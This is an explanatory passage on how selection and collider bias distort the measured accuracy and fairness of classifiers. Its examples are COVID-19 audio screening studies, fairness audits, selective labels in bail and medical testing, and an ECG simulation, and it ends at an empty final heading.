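The formula for Berkson's hospital patients also applies to study recruitment, which multiplies the population's odds ratio by (s11 × s00) ÷ (s10 × s01). Here s11 is the chance of recruitment for infected people with a cough, s10 for infected people without one, s01 for uninfected people with a cough and s00 for people with neither. The odds ratio in the town is 1 and the factor is (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 8, so the odds ratio in the study is 8. Counting the participants gives the same answer, (160 × 720) ÷ (80 × 180) = 8.

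Recruitment can depend on both infection and coughing without creating an association between them. Suppose that infection makes recruitment four times as likely and a cough doubles it, so that the chance of recruitment is 80% for infected people with a cough, 40% for infected people without one, 20% for uninfected people with a cough and 10% for uninfected people without one. Recruitment then multiplies the odds ratio between infection and coughing by (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2) = 1. The study still recruits 160 infected people with a cough, but the classifier flags 33% of both infected and uninfected participants, and its AUROC is 0.50. Both percentages are higher than the 20% in the town, but the classifier no longer looks useful.

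Recruitment can also lower the measured AUROC. If the study recruited 80% of the people with an infection, a cough or both, and 10% of those with neither, the factor would be 0.125. Coughing would seem to protect against infection, and the classifier's AUROC would be 0.27.

Analysts who know the chances of recruitment can reverse the distortion by inverse probability weighting, which counts each participant as one divided by their chance of being in the study. In the original example, the 160 infected people with a cough count as 160 ÷ 0.8 = 200, and the other three groups count as 800, 1,800 and 7,200, exactly as in the town. For any classifier,

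weighted sensitivity = sum of 1/s over the infected participants it flags ÷ sum of 1/s over all infected participants,

where s is each participant's chance of recruitment. Here this gives 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%. The false-positive rate has the same form, with uninfected participants in place of infected ones. The method works only if every kind of person had some chance of recruitment and the analysts know that chance or can estimate it well.

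### Recordings of COVID-19 patients

Many studies of COVID-19 audio recruited people much as the invented study did. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 papers published by July 2022 that reported some success at identifying the infection from sounds such as coughs. Of these, 44 reported an AUROC or F1 score above 0.90.

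For their own test, the researchers used recordings from 67,842 people in the UK, of whom 23,514 had tested positive by PCR, the standard laboratory test. *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main sources of participants. One was REACT-1, a survey that invited a random sample of people in England to take a test whether or not they felt ill. The other was the government's Test and Trace service, which most people used because they had symptoms. The organisers added Test and Trace to get more positive cases, and at first they mainly contacted people who had tested positive.

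Infected people entered the data mostly through a service for people with symptoms, while many uninfected people entered through a random survey, so infected people without symptoms had little chance of being included. Coppock and colleagues put the correlation between infection and having any symptoms at 0.66 under this kind of enrolment, compared with 0.15 in a random sample of a population in which 2% were infected.

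Part of that difference arises because infected people made up a larger share of the participants than of the population. If 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms, the correlation is about 0.15 when 2% of people are infected and about 0.45 when 35% are, as in these data. Recruiting extra infected people without regard to their symptoms would therefore raise the correlation but leave a model's AUROC unchanged. The remaining rise, from about 0.45 to 0.66, suggests that symptoms predicted infection better among the participants than in the population.

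The best model was a neural network that other researchers had first trained on a large collection of general audio. It worked best on recordings of participants reading a sentence aloud. Coppock and colleagues tested it on several sets of participants.

| Test set | AUROC of the audio model | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of participants | 0.846 | Telling apart people who were recruited in this way |
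| Participants chosen to resemble the general population | 0.733 | Screening the public |
| Infected and uninfected participants matched on symptoms and other traits | 0.619 | Telling apart people who report the same symptoms |

The matched set had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each for every combination of age band, gender, recruitment source and six answers about symptoms and asthma. Matching removes the bias from symptom-based recruitment because people in each matched group have the same symptoms, so symptoms can't make some of them more likely to be recruited than others. Infection still can, but that changes how many infected people are in the group, not how their recordings sound. This reasoning fails if something else audible, such as the severity of a cough, also affected who took part.

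A poor choice of training data does not seem to explain the low score. When the researchers trained the network on matched participants as well, its AUROC was 0.635 in the matched test and 0.604 in a second matched test of people who joined after November 2021.

### Whether to match on symptoms

Symptoms are partly an effect of the infection, which makes them a mediator between infection and sound. If the virus makes someone cough and a model detects the cough, the model is using a real sign of the disease. Matching on symptoms removes that sign, so the matched figure of 0.619 understates how well audio can detect infection.

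Coppock and colleagues accept that matching changes the question. They were looking for a sound that the virus causes but people cannot notice and report themselves, since asking about a cough is easier than analysing a recording of one. If an app can ask its users about their symptoms, its developers need to know what the recording adds to the answers. This argument is weaker where people have a reason to hide their symptoms, for example at a border, because a recording could then be useful even if it revealed only a cough.

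The test set that resembles the general population is the relevant one for screening the public. The researchers selected participants for it so that 65% of the infected people and 20% of the uninfected people had symptoms, and both groups had the same ages and an equal number of men and women. A model that used only symptoms and personal details, such as age and smoking, had an AUROC of 0.757, slightly better than the audio model's 0.733. A single yes-or-no question about symptoms would score (65% + 80%) ÷ 2, or 0.725, about the same as the audio model. But the researchers assumed these symptom rates, and infected people who sought a test may have had worse symptoms than others who reported the same ones.

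Using symptoms and audio together raised the AUROC to 0.787. The gain of 0.03 was statistically significant, so the title's "no evidence" is too strong if it refers to this measure. The researchers based their conclusion on the practical value of screening. Leaving aside any harm from false reassurance, they calculate the benefit per person as

prevalence × sensitivity × (R − e) − (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × e,

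where R is the number of infections prevented when an infected person isolates and e is the cost of isolating one person, measured in infections. Suppose that 2% of people are infected, R is 1 and everybody with symptoms isolates. With e at 0.02, the benefit is equivalent to about 9 prevented infections per 1,000 people. With e at 0.2, there is a net loss equivalent to about 29 infections. Adding audio to the symptoms model increased the benefit for some values of prevalence, R and e, and reduced it for others.

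The matched AUROC of 0.619 is still better than chance, which could mean that infection changes the voice in a way people do not notice. To look for other explanations, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. A simpler model's AUROC then fell from 0.60 to 0.55. It should have fallen to 0.50 if the model had relied only on the sound of infection. This suggests that some unrecorded difference between the groups remained, though the researchers do not regard the result as conclusive. One possible difference is that many participants knew their test results when they made the recordings, and Budd and colleagues note that a person's emotional state may affect a deliberate cough.

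### Other studies of COVID-19 audio

An earlier study, *Sounds of COVID-19* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2022), controlled for several kinds of recruitment bias but not for symptoms. It used 5,240 samples from 2,478 English speakers, collected through an app. It balanced age and gender, and nobody appeared in both the training and the test data. The AUROC was 0.71.

Han and colleagues then deliberately introduced biases, and in some versions the AUROC rose to as high as 0.90. In one version, 85% of the uninfected people were women. The model learned to treat women as healthy, and it detected only 23% of the infected women while correctly classifying 93% of the uninfected ones. In another, Italian speakers were over-represented among the infected people, and the model labelled nearly every uninfected Italian speaker as infected. A single overall AUROC can hide these errors, which would be obvious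 in separate figures for women or for Italian speakers.

In the main result's data, 84% of the infected people and 49% of the uninfected people reported symptoms. A yes-or-no question about symptoms would therefore score 0.675, close to the model's 0.71. Still, the model did not detect only symptoms. Among people without symptoms, it flagged 50% of the infected and 15% of the uninfected, although the 50% comes from so few people that its confidence interval runs from 25% to 76%. On Han and colleagues' test data, Coppock and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.81 for a model that used symptoms, compared with 0.68 for their own cough model and 0.66 for the original cough model.

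In *SympCoughNet*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2025) used the same UK collection and cited the study by Coppock and colleagues, which had warned about recruitment, but they divided participants into training and test sets at random and did not match them on symptoms. Their model, which used a cough recording and 14 answers about symptoms, had an AUROC of 0.947 and an accuracy of 89.3%. Without the answers, the AUROC was 0.813 and the accuracy 75.2%.

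A small network that used only the symptoms was 81.8% accurate, so symptoms alone again predicted infection better than coughs alone. Adding the recording raised accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from audible effects of infection, but recordings also contain clues to age and sex, which recruitment could have linked to infection. Testing on a random split of the data cannot separate these two explanations.

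Lin and colleagues argue that balancing the training data would leave too few cases and might lead the model to learn other irrelevant cues. They instead controlled for symptoms during testing by reporting separate results for people with each symptom. The AUROC was 0.85 among people with a cough and only 0.64 among those who had lost their sense of taste. Accuracy in the second group was 95%, which is possible despite the low AUROC because nearly everyone in it was infected. But people who share one symptom can differ in the other 13, and the model still had their answers about those symptoms. The separate results therefore do not show what the recording adds for people with identical symptoms.

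The effects of recruitment are easier to correct for when researchers plan for them. Coppock and colleagues recommend publishing the recruitment criteria with the recordings and enrolling people who can later be matched, because matching wastes many participants when it isn't planned for. They also recommend reporting how much a model adds to existing methods.

### Colliders among the variables in a fairness audit

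The audio studies restricted their data based on a collider. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (2016) also counts adjusting for a collider as collider bias. Fairness auditors can easily do this because they try to compare people who are alike in every recorded respect, and the records may include consequences of the outcome they are studying.

*Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes an agency that audits a company's classifier without access to its training data. The agency could use a situation test, modeled on a method for detecting discrimination by employers. It would give the classifier two records that differ only in race and check whether the predictions differ.

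In one example, a classifier predicts salaries from race, education and suburb. It predicts a high salary for everyone in suburb A and a low one for everyone in suburb B. A test that compares Black and White people with the same education in the same suburb finds no difference. But two-thirds of the White people live in suburb A, compared with one-third of the Black people, so equally educated White people are twice as likely to get a high prediction. In the causal diagram, race and salary both influence where people live, so suburb is a collider. Holding it fixed creates an association between race and salary that can cancel out real discrimination.

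The situation test correctly shows that changing only the race in a record does not change this classifier's prediction. But it gives the wrong answer if the agency wants to know whether people with the same qualifications receive the same predictions regardless of race.

Xu and colleagues prove which variables an auditor should hold fixed to measure the direct effect of race on an outcome such as salary. The auditor should include all the other direct causes of the outcome and leave out the outcome's consequences. The auditor may also include indirect causes, and so does not have to distinguish them from direct ones. To leave suburb out of a classifier that uses it, the auditor averages the predictions over suburbs.

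Their formula for this average is flawed because it weights each suburb by its share of the whole population, whereas the average prediction for a group depends on where that group's members live. In the salary example, half of all the people live in each suburb, so the formula gives both races a 50% chance of a high prediction and shows no discrimination. Weighting by where equally educated people of each race live gives 67% for White people and 33% for Black people, which is the difference the researchers set out to detect.

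The experiments are better evidence for leaving out colliders than for this formula. In five simulated data sets of 50,000 records, the average error in the estimated effect was between 0.14 and 0.15 when the analysis included a collider and about 0.07 when it did not.

The researchers also used census records of 46,447 people's incomes and added an artificial suburb variable that depended on race and salary. Including it raised the accuracy of four classifiers from about 81% to 90%, so a company would have a reason to use such a variable. The researchers then audited random samples of 1% of the records. Their method found between 1 and 15 percentage points more of the truly unfair cases than the ordinary situation test did, depending on the classifier. The share of cases it flagged that were truly unfair was 12 to 19 points higher. These gains depend on the strength of the artificial collider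 and on the auditor knowing the causes of salary.

People who feel unfairly treated are more likely to complain, so the people whose cases an agency examines are also a selected group. Xu and colleagues found that an audit based on comparing such cases with each other became less reliable as the share of unfair cases moved away from the population's 15%. Their method was less sensitive to this because it sends new records to the classifier instead of relying on the complainants to represent everyone.

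### How large the error in a fairness measure can be

*Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) defines the bias in a fairness measure as the measured discrimination minus the true discrimination. It derives formulas for four sources of bias: confounding, selection, measurement error and interaction between two traits, such as gender and political belief.

Their example of confounding is a system that selects job candidates and that critics suspect of favouring conservatives. In the example, richer candidates are more often conservative and are also more likely to be selected, because they could afford better training. With some rearrangement, the formula for the bias in the measured gap is

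bias = [P(rich among liberals) − P(rich)] × [(a − b) + (c − d) × P(liberal) ÷ P(conservative)],

where a and b are the selection rates of poor and rich liberals, and c and d are those of poor and rich conservatives. The bias is zero if wealth is unrelated to political belief, because the first bracket is then zero. It is also zero if wealth does not affect selection, because a then equals b and c equals d.

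Suppose that half of the candidates are liberal and half are rich, but only 30% of the liberals are rich. Suppose also that the system selects 40% of rich candidates and 20% of poor ones, whatever their political beliefs. The formula gives (0.3 − 0.5) × [(0.2 − 0.4) + (0.2 − 0.4)] = 0.08. Conservatives would appear to have an advantage of 8 percentage points, although the system ignores political belief.

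For selection bias, Binkytė and colleagues imagine that the data come mainly from labour-union records. Liberals are more likely to join a union, and so are people who get the job. Suppose that the true selection rate is 20% for both groups. The records contain 50% of selected liberals, 40% of rejected liberals, 40% of selected conservatives and 10% of rejected conservatives. The measured rates are then

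liberals: (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 24%

conservatives: (0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 50%.

The records show a 26-point gap where none exists. They omit most of the conservatives who failed to get a job, so the conservatives they include look unusually successful.

An auditor with complete data could create a similar error by adjusting for union membership in a regression. Binkytė and colleagues use a standard formula for variables on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If r(A,Y) is the correlation between the group trait and the outcome, and W is the variable the auditor adjusts for, then

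adjusted coefficient = [r(A,Y) − r(A,W) × r(Y,W)] ÷ [1 − r(A,W)²].

If A and Y are unrelated and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the collider W, adjusting for W gives a coefficient of −0.25 ÷ 0.75, or −0.33, so A and Y appear negatively related. With correlations of 0.2, the coefficient would be only −0.04, so adjusting for a weak collider may do little harm.

### Correcting fairness measures with unlabelled data

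Auditors seldom know each person's chance of entering the data, but they may have a second data set that represents the target population and lacks only the outcomes. A bank, for instance, has details of everyone who applied for a loan. In *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025) use such unlabelled data to estimate weights for the labelled cases.

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues have to assume something about how selection changed the labelled data. Covariate shift or label shift could describe how the sample differs from the population, or how groups of people differ from each other, but the researchers consider both assumptions too restrictive for most real data. They assume instead that the positive cases and the negative cases each consist of several overlapping subtypes. Under this assumption, selection can change how common each subtype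 is, but not the distribution of inputs within a subtype. Groups of people can also differ in how common each subtype is.

Suppose that 80% of a group's patients with a disease have a typical form, which a model detects 90% of the time, and 20% have an unusual form, which it detects 40% of the time. The true sensitivity is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. If doctors often overlook the unusual form, it may account for only 5% of the labelled patients, and the measured sensitivity would then be 87.5%. Weighting each typical patient by 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84 and each unusual patient by 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4 brings the estimate back to 80%. Without this correction, the model would seem 7.5 points more sensitive for this group than for another group with the same true sensitivity and representative labels.

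Nobody knows the subtypes in advance, so the method has to estimate them. It assumes that the inputs within each subtype follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in several dimensions. It starts with a rough guess at the subtypes and calculates the probability that each case belongs to each one. It then uses these probabilities to update the centre, spread and frequency of every subtype, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. A labelled positive case can belong only to a positive subtype, while an unlabelled case can belong to any. The method uses the unlabelled data to estimate how common each subtype is in each group of the population.

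There are two versions of the weights. For positive cases with inputs x in group g, they are

weight 1 = frequency of x among the group's positive cases in the population ÷ its frequency among the group's labelled positive cases

weight 2 = frequency of x among the group's positive cases in the population ÷ its frequency among all labelled positive cases.

The estimated sensitivity is the average of weight × prediction over the relevant labelled positive cases, where the prediction is 1 if the model flags the case and 0 if not. The second version uses labelled cases from every group, so it is more stable when one group is small. It also works if the labelled data do not record group membership. A labelled case from one group can replace a similar case from another because the model's prediction depends only on the inputs.

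De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues tested both versions on simulated data sets of 25,000 cases in two groups, with labels for either half or a tenth of the cases. They estimated the gaps between the groups in sensitivity, false-positive rate and positive predictive value. With the strongest selection bias, the uncorrected estimates were off by an average of 25 to 40 percentage points. The corrected estimates had much smaller errors, which grew only slightly as the bias increased. The first version performed worse when labels were scarce and one group made up only 5% of the labelled cases.

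This test was favourable because the simulated subtypes followed normal distributions, as the method assumes, and the researchers supplied the number of subtypes. The results show that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but not how it performs when selection also changes the mix of cases within a subtype.

The researchers then applied the second version to MutPred2, a model that predicts whether a small change in a gene causes disease. The labelled data came from ClinVar, a database of gene variants found mostly in patients, which over-represents well-studied genes and often omits the patients' ancestry. The unlabelled data were 851,704 variants, each observed in only one ancestry group, from gnomAD, a collection from the general population. Without ancestry in the labelled data, the researchers could not have calculated the gap between groups in the usual way.

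They compared variants from Europeans (excluding Finns) with those from four other groups, using three thresholds and three measures of fairness. Of the 36 differences, 15 were statistically significant, but all were small. Sensitivity differed most between European variants (56.6%) and African and African American ones (55.5%). Positive predictive value differed most between European variants (84.0%) and Middle Eastern ones (82.0%). European variants also had higher false-positive rates, by at most half a percentage point. Slightly lower thresholds for the other groups might therefore reduce the gaps in both sensitivity and false-positive rate.

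De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues conclude that there is minimal evidence of unfairness in MutPred2. The true gaps are unknown here, unlike in the simulations, so this conclusion depends on the assumption about subtypes. A harmful kind of variant that is missing from ClinVar altogether would have no labelled cases to weight. The analysis also left out the 42% of gnomAD variants with frequency data that occur in more than one ancestry group, and the model's accuracy may differ for those.

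## When outcomes are recorded only for people someone chose to test or release

When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the records later show whether the defendant came to court and whether they were arrested again, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Medical records have similar gaps, because when a doctor orders no test, there is usually no record of whether the patient had the disease. Such outcomes are called selective labels because they are recorded only for people whom someone chose to release or test.

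A model trained on released defendants estimates the chance of reoffending among defendants with certain traits whom a judge has found fit for release, not among all defendants with those traits (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). An evaluation on the same defendants has the same limitation. In the COVID-19 audio studies, the people whom recruiters missed were absent from the data altogether. With selective labels, the model can usually score everybody and only some outcomes are missing, so analysts have more data to work with.

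### Verification bias and the Begg–Greenes correction

In medicine the older name for this problem is verification bias. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and doctors then send 80% of the flagged patients but only 10% of the others for a definitive test.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 800 |
| Patients who are ill | 100 | 40 |
| Patients tested | 160 | 80 |
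| Tested patients who are ill | 80 | 4 |

The model's true sensitivity is 100 ÷ 140, or 71%, and its specificity is 760 ÷ 860, or 88%. Among tested patients, its sensitivity is 80 ÷ 84, or 95%, and its specificity is 76 ÷ 156, or 49%. The doctors tested few unflagged patients, so the tested group excludes most of the ill patients the model missed and most of the healthy patients it correctly left unflagged.

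Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It relies on the fact that selection based only on a model's result does not change how often flagged and unflagged patients are ill. In the example, 50% of the tested flagged patients are ill and 5% of the tested unflagged ones. Applying these rates to all 200 flagged and all 800 unflagged patients gives 100 and 40 ill patients, and so the true sensitivity:

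sensitivity = (n1 × p1) ÷ (n1 × p1 + n0 × p0),

where n1 and n0 are the numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, and p1 and p0 are the shares of tested patients in each group who are ill.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same model result, doctors choose whom to test independently of who is ill. But doctors usually try to test the patients who are more likely to be ill. Suppose they notice symptoms that aren't in the model's data, so that 16 of the 80 unflagged patients they test are ill, instead of 4. With the correction, we would then estimate that 20% of all unflagged patients are ill and that the model's sensitivity is 38%. The uncorrected estimate of sensitivity would be 83%, which is closer to the true 71%.

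Analysts can relax the assumption by correcting separately for each group of patients with the same recorded symptoms, or by using inverse probability weighting. Both methods require every kind of patient to have some chance of being tested. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that data with selective labels rarely meet this condition, because experts who are sure about a case all make the same decision. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so there may be no released murder defendants to weight.

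Their remedy is to treat the experts' decision as the outcome wherever the experts almost always agree. They tried it on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using only the first call about each of 47,305 children. The outcome, known only for calls that staff chose to investigate, was whether the child went into care within two years of the call. The remedy made little difference on the real data because staff dismissed few calls with near certainty. The researchers then altered the data so that it showed staff confidently and correctly dismissing many calls. A model trained only on investigated calls made serious errors on the dismissed ones, and a test on investigated calls did not reveal them. However, if all the experts share a bias, the remedy treats their biased decisions as true outcomes.

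### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) compares an algorithm with human judges using a method called contraction. The method uses differences in how many defendants judges release, so it doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done. The steps below use invented figures for judges who each see 1,000 defendants.

1. Start with the most lenient judge, who releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 reoffend.
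2. Have the algorithm rank those 900 by predicted risk.
3. Jail the riskiest ones on paper until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. If that judge releases 800, the algorithm jails 100 more.
4. Count the reoffenders among the 800 who are left. The records contain all their outcomes, because the lenient judge released them. If 70 of the 100 extra jailed defendants had reoffended, 110 reoffenders remain.
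5. Compare this with the stricter judge's result. If 150 of that judge's 800 released defendants reoffended, the algorithm has reduced reoffending from 15% to 11% of the caseload.

The release rates have to be equal because any judge can reduce reoffending by jailing more people.

Contraction requires courts to assign cases to judges at random, or nearly so, because a stricter judge might otherwise have had more dangerous defendants. The judges must also differ in leniency, and a lenient judge must have enough cases for a reliable count. Contraction cannot evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge, which here means a policy that releases over 90% of defendants.

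Strictly, the 11% is the result for the lenient judge and the algorithm combined. The judge had already jailed 100 people, perhaps because of something said in court that isn't in the algorithm's data. Working alone, the algorithm might have released some of them. The 11% is a good guide to how the algorithm would perform alone only if it would have jailed mostly the same 100 people.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls earlier uses of differences between judges largely heuristic. It treats the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, meaning that it changes who gets released but is unrelated to defendants' unrecorded traits. An instrument must also affect the outcome only through the decision, which would not hold if one judge released people with stricter curfews than other judges did. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans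 make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes more recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that clarifies the heuristics and estimates the main performance measures more efficiently.

### How much an algorithm could improve bail decisions

The best-known estimates come from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which also used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In one simulation, following an algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the researchers found that the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

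One objection is that judges may want something other than what the algorithm predicts. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) gives the example of a judge who is deliberately more lenient towards young defendants or those with unusual family circumstances. Such a judge would seem to make prediction errors when in fact they hold different values. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their results for violent crime and racial disparities address two aims judges might have. Other aims may not appear in the data. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), a later study of hotline calls, found that the recorded outcome, removal from the home, did not fully reflect the risk to some children whom staff treated as high-risk.

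But preferences do not seem to explain every judge's decisions. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that Ashesh Rambachan examined 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. At least 32% of the judges made decisions inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, meaning roughly that no stable preferences combined with accurate risk estimates could explain them. This is evidence that those judges made real mistakes, but it does not measure how much crime or jailing an algorithm would prevent.

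The simulated gains also depend on judges following the algorithm's recommendations. Albright found that lenient recommendations made Kentucky judges 50% more likely to set lenient bail. But the judges overrode these recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. A policy that reduces racial disparities in a simulation could therefore have a different effect in court.

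### Measuring discrimination with randomly assigned judges

Selective labels also make it hard to audit whether an algorithm treats equally risky Black and white defendants alike. Auditors can observe reoffending only among defendants whom judges released, and judges may have released Black and white defendants by different standards. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that fairness measures calculated only from labelled cases can be highly misleading. They estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with the same recorded traits. Using this method, they found that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, produced larger disparities between Black and white defendants than any model of similar accuracy in the class they searched. The method assumes that judges relied on no relevant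 information outside the records.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, avoid this assumption by using the near-random assignment of judges in New York City. They define discrimination as the average difference between the rates at which an algorithm recommends release for white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning that they would or would not miss court or be rearrested if released. For each race, let

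- t be the share of defendants whom the algorithm recommends releasing,
- μ be the share who would commit misconduct if released, and
- ρ be the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm recommends releasing.

The algorithm then recommends release for ρ ÷ μ of the defendants who would commit misconduct and (t − ρ) ÷ (1 − μ) of those who would not. The measure of discrimination is the average of the white–Black differences in these two rates, weighted by how common misconduct and good conduct would be among all defendants. The records give t, since the algorithm can score everyone. Only μ and ρ are unknown for each race, which makes four unknown numbers in total.

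If a judge released everyone, all four could be calculated, because outcomes would be recorded for every defendant in a random caseload. No such judge exists, so Arnold and colleagues plot each judge's results against the judge's release rate and extend the trend to 100%. Suppose that judges release 60%, 70% and 80% of a group, and that 20%, 22% and 25% of those released, respectively, commit misconduct. A straight line fitted to these points reaches about 30% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate of μ. The researchers estimate ρ in the same way, from the share of released defendants who were recommended for release and committed misconduct.

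The estimates showed that a machine-learning algorithm discriminated against Black defendants even though race was not among its inputs. When its overall release rate was set to the city's average of 73%, it recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for equally risky Black defendants. This difference explained 77% of the total racial gap in its recommendations. It arose mainly among defendants who would commit misconduct, and it grew as the algorithm's release rate rose. A simpler algorithm, modelled on a widely used risk tool, discriminated about as much. In a companion study of judges' decisions, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) attributed two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to unequal treatment of equally risky defendants.

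The extrapolation is the weakest step. A curve that passes exactly through the three invented points above reaches 34% at full release, not 30%. If t is 70% and ρ is 12%, using 34% lowers the estimated release rate from 40% to 35% for defendants who would commit misconduct and raises it from 83% to 88% for the others. If 30% of all defendants would commit misconduct, the group's weighted average rises from 70% to 72%. A 2-point error in one group's estimate would matter when the gap is 8 points.

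Many studies of judges also assume that a judge who is stricter overall is at least as strict with every kind of person. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which this assumption fails. One judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, while another finds 55% and 45% liable. The first judge is stricter overall but much more lenient with careful people. Arnold and colleagues do not need the assumption, but their trend would still be unreliable if the most lenient judges chose whom to release differently from the rest.

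The definition of discrimination is also disputed. Arnold and colleagues use one close to equalised odds, so even a perfectly calibrated algorithm could have a gap of 8 points just because its inputs differ between groups. They intend to count such gaps because the defendants being compared are equally risky, even if their inputs differ. The outcome also depends partly on policing. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, defendants of different races with an equal chance of rearrest have not behaved equally.

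### Unequal testing between groups

Hospital data often list untested people as healthy, which obscures the fact that their outcomes are missing. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) study what they call disparate censorship, in which this happens more in some groups than in others.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 people in Group A and in Group B are ill, and that a model flags 15 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 healthy people. Doctors diagnose 80% of the ill people in Group A but only 40% in Group B, whether or not the model flags them, and everyone else counts as healthy.

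| | True value in both groups | Measured in Group A | Measured in Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 20% | 16% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 13% | 18% |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 52% | 26% |

The model works equally well for both groups, but its alerts seem half as reliable in Group B. An auditor might conclude that it flags too many people in that group. Raising the threshold for Group B would make the model miss more illness in a group whose illness doctors already miss more often.

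A model trained on these labels would also learn that people in Group B are less often ill, and it would score better for this when tested on the same kind of labels. Chang and Wiens instead propose an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating how likely each untested person is to be ill and refitting the model to those estimates. The estimates depend on assumptions about how doctors decide whom to test, because the data contain no results for untested people.

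### Heart tracings that predict risk backwards

Selective testing can make a model look too accurate, and Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that it can also lead a model to give the lowest scores to the untested patients at greatest risk. Their models use electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the syndrome by catheterisation, passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries, and they do this only for patients they suspect of having it.

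Some forms of the syndrome alter the tracing and others may not. Consider an idealised form that never shows on the ECG and is equally common whatever the tracing looks like. For a given tracing, let a be the chance of catheterisation for patients who have this undetectable disease, and b the chance for patients who do not. By Bayes' rule,

odds of undetectable disease among tested patients = odds in the population × a ÷ b

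odds of undetectable disease among untested patients = odds in the population × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b).

A patient with an alarming tracing is likely to be tested whether or not they have the disease. A patient with a reassuring tracing usually needs another reason to be tested, such as severe pain. Pain is more common in people with the disease, so among patients with reassuring tracings, those with the disease are much more likely to be tested than those without it. Disease is therefore more common among tested patients with reassuring tracings than among all patients with reassuring tracings. Testing is a collider here because both the tracing and the symptoms affect who is tested.

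The researchers' simulation gives the size of the effect. The tracing has a risk level x between 0 and 1. A clinical warning sign that the model cannot see appears in 90% of people with undetectable disease and 10% of others. Doctors test 90% of patients with the warning sign, and a share of 0.05 + 0.85x of those without it. At the lowest-risk tracing (x = 0),

a = 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815

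b = 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135.

Counting only tested patients therefore multiplies the odds of undetectable disease by about 6. At the highest-risk tracing (x = 1), doctors test 90% of patients with or without the warning sign, so a and b are equal and the odds do not change.

In the main version of the simulation, 32% of the population has undetectable disease, which accounts for 70% of all cases. Among the remaining people, 5% of those at x = 0 and 35% of those at x = 1 have detectable disease.

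| | Lowest-risk tracing | Highest-risk tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 35% | 56% |
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

A model that perfectly learned the risks of tested patients would rate the reassuring tracing as more dangerous than the alarming one. Among untested patients, the alarming tracing is more dangerous, so the model's AUROC there is 0.38, and more training data from tested patients would not improve it.

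The reversal required both selective testing and undetectable disease. When the researchers gradually replaced random testing with the policy above, the AUROC among untested patients fell below chance only after the change was about 60% complete. Under the full policy, it fell below chance once 35% to 40% of cases were undetectable. A model trained only on the detectable disease stayed above chance throughout.

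Weighting can correct the error only if the analysts know why doctors tested each patient. Weights based on the tracing alone left the AUROC at 0.378, because they change how much each kind of tracing counts but not how often tested patients with that tracing are ill. Weights based on each patient's true probability of being tested, including the effect of the warning sign, raised it to 0.638. Training on detectable disease alone also gave 0.638, though the predicted risks were less accurate for the disease as a whole.

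### Results from real patients

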